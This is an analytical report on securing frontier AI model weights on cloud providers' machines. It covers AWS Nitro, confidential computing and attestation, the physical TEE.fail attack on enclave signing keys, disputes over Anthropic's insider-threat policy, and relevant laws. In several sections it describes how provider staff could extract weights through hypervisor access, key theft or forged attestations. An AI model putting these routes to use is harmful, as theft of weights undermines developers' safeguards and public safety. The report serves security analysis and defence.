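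The final stage is a managed model service, where the lab gives the provider a copy of the weights and the provider encrypts it with a key the provider controls. The provider's staff and software that run the service could copy the weights, and the lab can't cut off their access by changing its own rules. The lab's limits on outgoing data and its two-person approval don't apply there either.

When a cloud provider hosts a lab's models, the lab has to ask the provider for protections equivalent to its own. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required partners that host its models to separate them from other systems, protect them against insiders, log access, have more than one person review code, test their defences by simulated attack, and require approval for access to model deployments. By February 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Anthropic's best public model, so all three had to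 meet these requirements. A separate version for national security work ran in AWS's clouds for secret and top-secret data, and Anthropic did not monitor how customers used it.

If the lab operates the machines behind the managed service, it keeps control of the key, and the arrangement is the same as for any other inference machine. Otherwise the checkpoint exists in at least four places, and some of the keys to its encrypted copies belong to the lab and others to the provider. The copies on the training cluster's disks remain until someone deletes them.

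### Sorting the attack categories

Each of RAND's nine attack categories can be assigned to the cloud provider or the lab, whichever does more to defend against it. The assignments below are this report's, not RAND's, and assume that the lab runs its own software on rented machines.

| RAND's category | Mainly in whose hands? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Shared | The provider updates its hosts, and the lab updates everything above them |
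| Using stolen passwords or keys | Lab | The lab issues the logins and manages the devices |
| Breaking the access-control system | Shared | The provider builds the cloud's permission system, and the lab runs its own login systems |
| Bypassing access control through a misconfiguration or forgotten copy | Lab | The lab writes the settings and decides where copies go |
| AI-specific attacks | Lab | The lab runs the machine-learning software and answers the queries |
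| Eavesdropping and access to closed networks | Provider | The provider owns the cables, switches and server rooms |
| Physical access | Provider | The provider controls the building, though the lab guards its own offices |
| Attacks through suppliers | Shared | The provider buys the hardware, and the lab chooses its software libraries |
| Attacks on people | Shared | Each company hires and vets its own staff |

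When a lab and its cloud provider share responsibility for security, a failure by either can be enough to lose the weights. Attacks through suppliers are a special case because the provider is one of the lab's suppliers. Anthropic counts attacks on its cloud providers as attacks of this kind.

Responsibilities are divided differently for a copy of the model weights held in a managed model service. There the provider issues the logins, writes the settings and runs the machine-learning software, so it is mainly responsible for these three categories, which the lab otherwise handles. To protect that copy, the lab relies on the terms it negotiated and what it can verify.

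## Can the cloud provider's own staff reach the weights?

An ordinary administrator at Amazon probably cannot reach the weights, because AWS has built its cloud without a way for its staff to look inside a customer's machine. Someone who can physically open the server has a better chance, and a provider whose executives ordered the theft would have the best chance. The evidence that the weights are safe gets weaker in the same order. Much of it concerns AWS, which has made specific claims and hired an outside firm to review them.

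### Where encryption stops helping

Encrypting stored files and network traffic does not rule out access by the provider's staff, since the weights still have to be readable in a machine's memory while the model runs. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, these methods are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

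That leaves a provider's employee several routes. They might log in to the physical server and read the customer's memory through the hypervisor, or use the provider's management tools to copy the customer's machine and its disks. They might also obtain the key that decrypts the stored weights, install altered firmware, or attach a device to the hardware. On many systems, logging in is enough. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, notes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. His post promotes Amazon's alternative.

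### Amazon's Nitro System

That alternative is the Nitro System, which AWS launched in 2017 and now uses to run all its modern rented machines. Custom cards handle storage, networking and management separately from the processor that does the customer's work. A security chip guards the server's firmware against unauthorised changes. The minimal hypervisor has no command line or remote login, so nobody has the "root" account that gives administrators full control of most systems. Staff can maintain a server only through a limited set of commands, each of which requires authorisation and is logged.

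AWS says that, because of this design, nobody, including operators with the highest privileges, can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's machine or read its encrypted disks. When a rare fault appears, Amazon's engineers can't examine the live server, so they have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate test hardware. That extra work makes the claim a little more believable, because a hidden login would have let AWS avoid it.

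AWS also said that no employee could access data that customers send to an AI accelerator, whether an Nvidia GPU or Amazon's own Trainium. Its statement, reported by AWSInsider (2024), listed model weights among the data the operator must be unable to reach. AWS has also written the restrictions on its operators into its service terms, so a lab could sue for breach of contract if an operator took its weights.

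### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine seven claims about Nitro. Four are that Amazon's employees cannot log in to the server, reach customer content through an administrative command, read content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network disks, or read encrypted traffic. Two more are that every administrative command requires authorisation and that the system always logs it. The last is that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

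NCC's consultants concluded that the design fully supported all seven. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of their report, considered operators, Nitro's own developers and other Amazon staff as possible attackers. They found that operators can interact with a server only through the administrative commands. Operators' permissions expire quickly and limit how many machines each person can affect. In their view, the most a malicious operator could do would resemble a small hardware failure. Some machines would stop working, but the operator would learn nothing about what was on them.

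The consultants reviewed Nitro's design by interviewing its engineers, including the lead engineer, and reading internal documents. They ran no hands-on tests and did not examine how Amazon had implemented particular components. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the buildings. Redford and Kuan state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the system matches its design.

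A review of this kind can discover a back door that the company planned, provided its engineers tell the truth and its documents are accurate. It would miss a programming error in the hypervisor, or a feature that nobody mentioned. NCC's review also covers the system only as of early 2023 and offers no assurance about later changes. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a conference talk by another senior Amazon engineer, listed four items under independent validation. Only NCC's review comes from outside the company. The others are two Amazon white papers and the service terms.

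AWS has since begun to close the gap between design and code. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new part of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. Amazon's engineers have formally verified it, meaning they proved mathematically that the code keeps customers' machines apart in every case the proof covers. The proof, which is 330,000 lines long according to Wilson, covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. Amazon offers the component only on machines with its Graviton5 processor, so the proof does not cover the rest of its cloud. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, which would partly answer the objection that outsiders have to take its word.

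### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing replaces some of this trust with checks that the lab's own systems can make. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave. Other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, cannot read the memory inside it, and the usual debugging tools do not work there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how weights would get into such an area:

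1. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the service.
2. The lab builds a small program to load the weights and records its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The provider's server starts the program in the protected area. As each layer of software loads, the hardware takes its fingerprint.
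4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the data key so that only the temporary private key can open it, and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the accelerator.

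The provider's software carries all these messages but cannot read the secrets in them. If an employee swapped in a modified loading program, its fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key.

The procedure can still fail if an attacker learns the secret key with which the hardware signs attestations, because any machine can then present a convincing proof. A flaw in the approved program would also let an attacker steal the weights from inside the protected area. Fixing the flaw is not enough if the key service still accepts the old version's fingerprint, because the attacker can run the old version. If the provider alone compiles the program, the lab cannot be sure that the result matches the source code it inspected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results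 are identical.

Whether the provider's staff can reach the weights depends most on where the key service runs. The cloud's own service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider "essentially has access to it", both over the network and in the building, and could bypass its rules. A lab can instead run a key service on its own machine elsewhere, but then it has to build the service well and secure an outside connection. Or it can run one inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves that area. RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this last option, which is hard to build on some current systems because the protected area has no permanent storage.

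Amazon now supports the check in step 5, including on machines with accelerators. Before September 2025, a lab could set up an AWS machine so that even its own administrators had no access, but could not verify that a particular machine had that setup. AWS then made attestation of whole machines generally available and connected it to Amazon's key service (AWS 2025). Using the two together protects a lab well against its own staff and against hackers with stolen logins, but much less against Amazon, which designs the hardware that attestation relies on and runs the service that holds the key.

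### Which chips support it

The protected area has to include the accelerator, because the weights end up there. Ideally the accelerator has its own protected area, as Nvidia's H100 does. It receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them in its private memory and provides its own attestation. According to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Nvidia shipped this feature in 2023, and Google announced cloud machines that use it in May 2025.

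However, a frontier model runs on many GPUs at once, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper did not cover the connections between GPUs. Nvidia has since addressed those connections. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that confidential computing would extend across a whole rack of 72 of Nvidia's next GPUs, and that partners would offer the system from the second half of the year.

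AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Amazon's Trainium2 machines, along with many Nvidia ones, among those that can attest to their software. With Trainium, the whole virtual machine acts as the protected area and the accelerator is attached to it, so the protection depends on Nitro. Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard attaching an accelerator in this way as weaker than building protection into the chip. The data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and the virtual machine's entire operating system has to be secure.

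It is not publicly established whether the Google TPUs that Anthropic rents now offer a confidential computing mode comparable to Nvidia's. This is a large gap, since Google is Anthropic's biggest host by contract value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite only Nvidia's H100 as having built-in support for confidential computing. Anthropic wrote at the time that not all accelerators fully supported it, but did not name the ones that did not.

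Although the chips support confidential computing, labs still seem mostly to be planning to use it for frontier models. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what the field most needed to do. Implementing confidential computing for components such as weights ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, which suggests that neither was in general use. Three of the study's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, so it is not wholly independent of the 2025 paper. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services built on this technology by mid-2027. VentureBeat reported that both companies' chief executives have endorsed Nvidia's new rack system,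 but a lab that buys the hardware need not turn on its confidential mode.

### What Anthropic asked for, and what it could not get

In the 2025 paper, each party assumes that the others might be attackers. The lab should not have to trust the cloud provider with its weights, and the provider should be able to prove that it cannot read them. Besides a protected area and an attestation, this requires the provider to guarantee that the hardware's signing key has not leaked. The provider should also limit what its operators can do through the cloud's administrative interfaces, since someone who can't log in to a machine may still be able to copy it or change its security settings. The paper cites Nitro as an example of such limits and NCC's review as an outside check on them.

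Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold confidential computing when the paper appeared in June 2025. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote that these products made "some of the guarantees" the paper described, but did not say which guarantees each provider lacked. In an accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic wrote that sharing encrypted memory between the main processor and an accelerator was not yet well established. Without it, Anthropic said, it could not fully protect the weights from a malicious hypervisor or from some physical attacks. In the meantime, it would rely on its computing providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor.

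Anthropic was therefore trusting its providers on the two points where their staff have the most power. The design it was working on would reduce how much of Anthropic's own software has to be secure, but it would still rely on the provider's hypervisor for isolation. A small loading program would run in its own virtual machine and be the only software that ever handled decrypted weights. It would accept only code that Anthropic's build system had signed after several engineers had reviewed it. The rest of the inference software could then change often, or even be compromised, without exposing the weights. Anthropic described the work as early and did not commit to a particular design.

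The paper also covers only inference, while training usually happens outside any protected area, which leaves unencrypted weights on the training machines and in the lab's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that models needing SL4 or SL5 protection could also be trained inside a protected area, so that not even the lab's staff could read the weights.

### When someone can touch the machine

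In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas in Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with inexpensive equipment, brief physical access to a server and control of its operating system can extract the keys that sign attestations. The attacker can then pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and receive the key to the weights from a key service, even if the service does its checks correctly.

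SC Media reported that the stolen keys could also defeat the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) concluded that the attack had beaten the latest protections from all three chipmakers. WireTap, an earlier attack of the same kind, worked on machines with an older type of memory.

The chipmakers did not dispute the result. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and Intel said it still considered them out of scope. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. The Hacker News reported no known evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

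The chipmakers' position is reasonable for most customers, who mainly fear hackers and other tenants. It is a problem for a lab that wants SL4, because RAND's benchmark requires protected areas that resist physical attack. Chips whose makers exclude such attacks cannot meet that requirement by themselves, so the lab must also rely on the building and its guards, which the cloud provider supplies when the machines are rented.

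TEE.fail does not directly apply to Nitro, which uses Amazon's own chips to isolate machines and sign attestations. According to Wilson's talk, the Nitro security chip protects against physical attacks. NCC Group did not review this protection, so the only support for the claim is still Amazon's word.

### A technician, an administrator and an order from the top

Technicians who replace faulty parts sometimes work alone with a server, but there is fairly good, though indirect, evidence that a lone technician would fail to steal the weights. They couldn't read a disk they took away if the lab had encrypted the data, and on AWS they have no login to the server. TEE.fail would require control of the operating system as well as a few minutes with the hardware, and a technician would normally have only the latter. Reading one server's memory would usually yield only part of a frontier model. A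 stolen signing key would be more serious, because it could lead to the key for the whole file. The evidence comes from what the known attacks require and what AWS says about its design, rather than from a published attempt to steal weights from a working AI server.

An administrator attacks through software, and the evidence of protection is strongest against this kind of attack, at least at AWS. NCC's review covered it directly, and Amazon has added the formal proof and the contract terms since the review or alongside it. The main remaining risk is an undiscovered flaw. Such flaws have turned up in protective hardware before. The Unmitigated Risk timeline includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated part of AMD's protection through software alone.

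This assurance does not extend to other hosts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention no outside review of operator access at Google or Microsoft, and do not discuss Oracle or SpaceX. Those four firms hold the largest contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic apart from Amazon's. Nitro alone also does not show that Amazon's staff are unable to reach the weights in a managed model service, where Amazon runs the software itself. Nitro keeps out the people who maintain the server, but the team that runs the service is the machine's user and can normally see what is inside it. Amazon could lock that team out with the attestation it sells to customers, and a lab would want proof that it had done so.

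An operation ordered by the provider's executives is the hardest case to rule out. They could combine the technician's access with the administrator's, remove servers from the racks for as long as they liked, and tell engineers to sign an altered hypervisor. Redford and Kuan judged that even a malicious operator or developer could not secretly add unauthorised functions to Nitro, partly because everyone with authority had incentives against it. That reasoning applies to individuals acting alone, but an order from executives would change the incentives.

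Attestation helps less here too, because Amazon controls the chips that sign the proof. With Nvidia's GPUs, another company's hardware provides the attestation, and a lab can keep its key service elsewhere. The provider would then have to break the hardware's security with a physical attack, which TEE.fail shows is possible. A theme of Wilson's talk is that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

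Publicly known technology therefore does not rule this case out, and the reasons to think it unlikely are mostly commercial and legal. Many employees would have to take part and keep quiet, and the provider could lose its other customers if it were discovered. The central dispute over Anthropic's policy is whether a lab's security promises must cover this case anyway. Anthropic has said it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key services, so that a single company would no longer decide which machines to trust.

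## What have labs promised, and what does the law require, for weights on rented machines?

In 2025 Anthropic promised to protect its more capable models against theft by corporate espionage teams. Its staff and an outside critic disagreed over whether this covered theft ordered by a cloud provider's executives. The policy that replaced the promise in February 2026 does not settle the question. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks have no specific rule for weights on another company's machines. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York make the developer responsible for its weights and do not require the host to protect them.

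### What Anthropic promised in 2025

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 applied from 14 May 2025 to 24 February 2026. Under it, a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard once it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, or once Anthropic could no longer rule this out. If Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling.

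The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

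A footnote to the words "internal employees" kept only basic insiders in scope, meaning those with no access to systems that process weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders working for a state.

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in the month that Anthropic activated the standard, introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It therefore expected that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights would not change the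 risk much. That reasoning is weaker if the exclusion also covers people at the cloud providers, because the group is then larger and some of its members work for competitors.

Version 2.2 covered rented machines by requiring Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even one with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that partners must have equivalent controls, including "insider threat protections". "Insider" here almost certainly includes the partner's own staff, although the policy's footnote concerns internal employees. This difference became central to the dispute.

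### The argument that Anthropic was breaking its promise

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports work on AI safety, argued that Anthropic was probably violating version 2.2. He had sent the company a similar text a month or two earlier, and published it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude as well. His argument has four premises:

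1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of its own hosts.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. If a senior executive at one of these firms ordered a theft, the firm's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

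If all four are true, Anthropic was not highly protected against a group it had listed as in scope. This holds even if a theft was unlikely, because Anthropic had promised protection against types of attacker, regardless of how motivated they were.

Habryka inferred the locations from the many cloud regions in which customers can use Claude. Region lists can overstate the number of sites, but his argument holds even if there are only a few ordinary data centres. He pointed out that a host could alter its logs of physical entry, or quietly direct a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choice. He thought Anthropic probably did not have its own camera feeds or tamper-proof records that would reveal this.

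He based his claim that a team could extract the weights on how hard it generally is to protect a running computer from someone who can open it, and on the confidential-inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. He took the protections that the paper recommends as a sign that Anthropic's hosts lacked some of them. This premise is plausible given the limits of hardware isolation. His further claim that the theft would not be very difficult has less support, since nobody has publicly demonstrated such a theft on a working cluster.

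Habryka thought an attempt unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and was unsure whether good security at Anthropic would be good or bad for the world. He suggested that weak security might discourage companies from racing to build expensive models that rivals could steal. He complained that the policy did not describe what Anthropic was doing, and wanted people to stop relying on such policies if they did not bind the companies that wrote them.

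He also said, more speculatively, that he understood Microsoft's data-centre security to be considerably worse than Amazon's or Google's, and that he suspected many attackers weaker than a state could now reach Claude's weights. He said he was not at all confident of this, and offered no specific evidence about the machines that run Claude.

Critics replied that no sensible executive would take the risk, since a theft would be a serious crime and discovery could cost the company far more than it gained. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights made Microsoft ten percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10%. The theft would then add about 3% to the company's expected value, so it would be worthwhile unless getting caught destroyed more than 30% of that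 value. He agreed that the bet looked bad in 2025 but thought such conditions could arise within months. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison for the executives who would give the order. In response, Habryka cited Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests despite the legal danger.

### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

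This rebuts the suspicion that Anthropic accepts lower standards from its hosts, but it contradicts none of Habryka's four premises. Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere and still be unable to stop a theft ordered by a host's executives. Habryka asked whether Clinton meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025 dealt with the concern. Clinton was therefore denying the premise about what Anthropic had promised.

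Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made the same point at more length. He wrote that the May 2025 change had put this kind of attack outside the policy. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them, citing a definition from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that insiders are hard to defend against and that a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. He also doubted that the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft, at least until AI becomes far more capable. At this level of capability, he was mainly concerned about terrorists, alone or in small groups, and thought theft by a large technology company would add little to that risk.

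Karnofsky's doubts about motive do not rebut Habryka's argument, since Habryka had already called an attempt unlikely. The definition of an insider does matter. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as insiders if the definition included everyone at the hosts with access to the relevant systems. He and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who did.

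The policy's footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, but Karnofsky had read it as meaning authorised access to the weights themselves. He asked colleagues why the footnote used the broader wording, but said he still did not know. In his last substantive reply, he wrote that he considered the attackers in scope to include partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them too, although the decision was not his and he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners.

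The two men ended up agreeing that a technician at a host is in scope, but disagreed about whether the technician could succeed. It remained unclear whether executives are in scope. An executive who has no authorised access to the weights but can order staff to open a server seems to be in scope on Karnofsky's reading. If so, Karnofsky's defence depends on the attack being too difficult, and Anthropic has published no evidence of this specific to its hosts.

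The wording of version 2.2 supports Habryka's view of who counts as an insider. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the change by the small number of employees involved. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. But Anthropic has another defence, which neither Clinton nor Karnofsky used. The policy excluded ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could be among them. Habryka rejected this defence because the theft would not require unknown software flaws and because more than ten organisations have comparable skills. His first objection is weak, since the policy excluded groups by capability, whatever method they use. His second is stronger, but nobody outside Anthropic knows which groups it had in mind.

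### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify the matter. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, has no definition of an insider, no list of attackers in and out of scope, and no clause on third-party environments. The changes listed for versions 3.1 to 3.4 concern other matters, such as capability thresholds and outside review.

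Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because the highest requirements were hard to meet alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the same models, it recommends that the industry keep individuals and small teams from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. A cloud provider is not an individual or a small team, so this threshold fits Karnofsky's view of the threat much better than version 2.2 did.

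Anthropic plans to maintain the ASL-3 protections it announced in May 2025, which included equivalent controls at partners. It has also said that it will keep its practices in line with its published Risk Reports or report noteworthy deviations. It is therefore reasonable to expect Anthropic to keep requiring those controls from hosts, but its policy no longer commits it to withstand corporate espionage teams.

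The recommendations for more advanced models are more relevant to cloud hosts. For models that could largely automate AI research, among others, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, strong enough to protect against the most capable plausible attackers, except companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, they could host Claude without counting as potential thieves. No such regime exists yet, so by Anthropic's reasoning a rival that hosts its weights still counts as a possible attacker. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unless its competitors act too.

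For the same models, it recommends controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". These would stop people inside the company from misusing a model, but they don't address a host's staff copying the weights.

Two provisions of Anthropic's policy could affect hosting agreements. The employee responsible for the policy must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Anthropic may also withhold parts of its Risk Reports to meet contractual obligations to third parties, so a hosting agreement could keep the host's security arrangements secret. Outside reviewers would normally see the withheld parts, but the policy requires a review only in limited cases, chiefly when a heavily redacted report covers models that have reached the threshold for automated AI research.

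### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets security requirements for models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability. A High model needs strong protection against theft before OpenAI deploys it. The framework lists controls such as layered defences, restricted access, supply-chain security and independent audits. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's clause on third-party environments and does not divide responsibility for these controls between OpenAI and its cloud providers. OpenAI has therefore made no public promise specific enough for a critic to test as Habryka tested Anthropic's.

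The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's levels address insiders from SL3 upwards, so Google DeepMind accepts at least an outline of an insider standard for models that greatly speed up AI research. The framework has no rule for hosts either. That matters less for an integrated firm, since most of the technicians who could touch its servers work for Google or its contractors. But Google also offers Gemini for installation in customers' own data centres, where it faces a problem similar to a standalone lab's.

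### What the law requires

Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not by itself break the law. Three AI laws address weight security.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
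| Who has the duty | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Duty on weights | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Similar to California's |
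| Reporting a theft | Within five days, under the Code | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, if it causes death or injury |
| Duty on the host | None as a host | None as a host | None as a host |

The European duty is the most demanding. The AI Act does not limit "physical infrastructure" to buildings the developer owns, so a lab is responsible for the security of rented machines it does not control. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, sets out what this involves. Signatories must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores weights, restrict physical access to data centres, and use confidential computing where appropriate. They must also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access unreleased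 weights. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

A standalone lab has to obtain several of these protections from its hosts by contract, and it remains answerable to the regulator if a host fails to provide them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not commit them to protect Claude or GPT.

Another European law, the NIS2 directive, does apply to cloud and data-centre companies, requiring them to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. It covers their services in general and sets no special standard for model weights.

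In California, a large developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording covers a cloud provider's employees whether or not they count as insiders, which is disputed. But the law sets no minimum level of security. A lab could publish a framework that openly excludes theft ordered by its cloud provider's executives, follow it faithfully, and comply. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model. The lab does not have to report a theft that injures nobody, so the public might never learn of one.

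California came closer to regulating hosts in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a frontier model, but it would not have required them to guard those customers' weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter on theft. It required protection against "sophisticated actors" and made the theft of weights a reportable incident whenever it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act's wording close to California's and removed most of that extra strictness.

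A host that takes a lab's weights would still break other laws. Under American trade-secret law, the lab could sue and prosecutors could seek prison sentences for the individuals involved. The law protects a secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it, which gives the lab another reason to write security terms into its hosting contracts. Trade-secret law punishes theft but does not require a host to have good guards or careful technicians. A lab depends on its contract for those, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the security terms it agreed with its hosts.

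## How well protected are the weights in practice?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences are probably good enough to stop most criminals but not a capable state. People who have studied the two companies think so, and Anthropic says much the same about itself, but outsiders can check little of this. The short public record of break-ins contains no known theft of either lab's weights. However, Chinese hackers used a stolen key to get into a large cloud provider's email service, and contractors used another to access one of Anthropic's most capable models.

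### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A lab at that level should stop crime syndicates and insiders but not leading states. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to the Reuters article that Daily Sabah published as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

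Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched security at both labs, gave a harsher view on the record. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes her as saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of the security needed against a state like China. It is unclear whether Rosen had seen the assessments or reached her view separately, so she may not be an independent third source.

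Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, an article on a small Pakistani technology site. Gupta reports only a milder reply, that Anthropic has invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments need to keep cooperating. Gupta and Daily Sabah mention RAND only as the author of the scale, so Anthropic's reported objection is the only evidence in these accounts that RAND made the assessments. None of the accounts cites a published assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which measures the labs failed, or whether the rating covers all their hosts or only their best-protected systems.

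An assessor without inside access can't count the people able to copy the weights or see how quickly someone responds to an alarm, and could have underrated Anthropic on such points. The objection matters less for the SL3 measures that are easier to judge from outside. A lab that sells its models through the ordinary commercial services of three large clouds would struggle to meet RAND's SL3 rules on cloud networks and on who guards the building, however good its internal controls are. The reported rating is roughly what one would expect from the hosting arrangements alone.

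Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop an employee with access, though SL3 controls are supposed to. Attack Surface AI's newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3.

The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of supply chains and restricting employees' access. She expected this to slow model improvement and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, which gives her current post as head of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the labs. A standalone lab would also need its hosts to make some of these changes.

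The story appeared two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The agency and other officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries might not need to make them itself. That gives states a reason to attempt an expensive operation, though the warning contains no evidence that one has tried.

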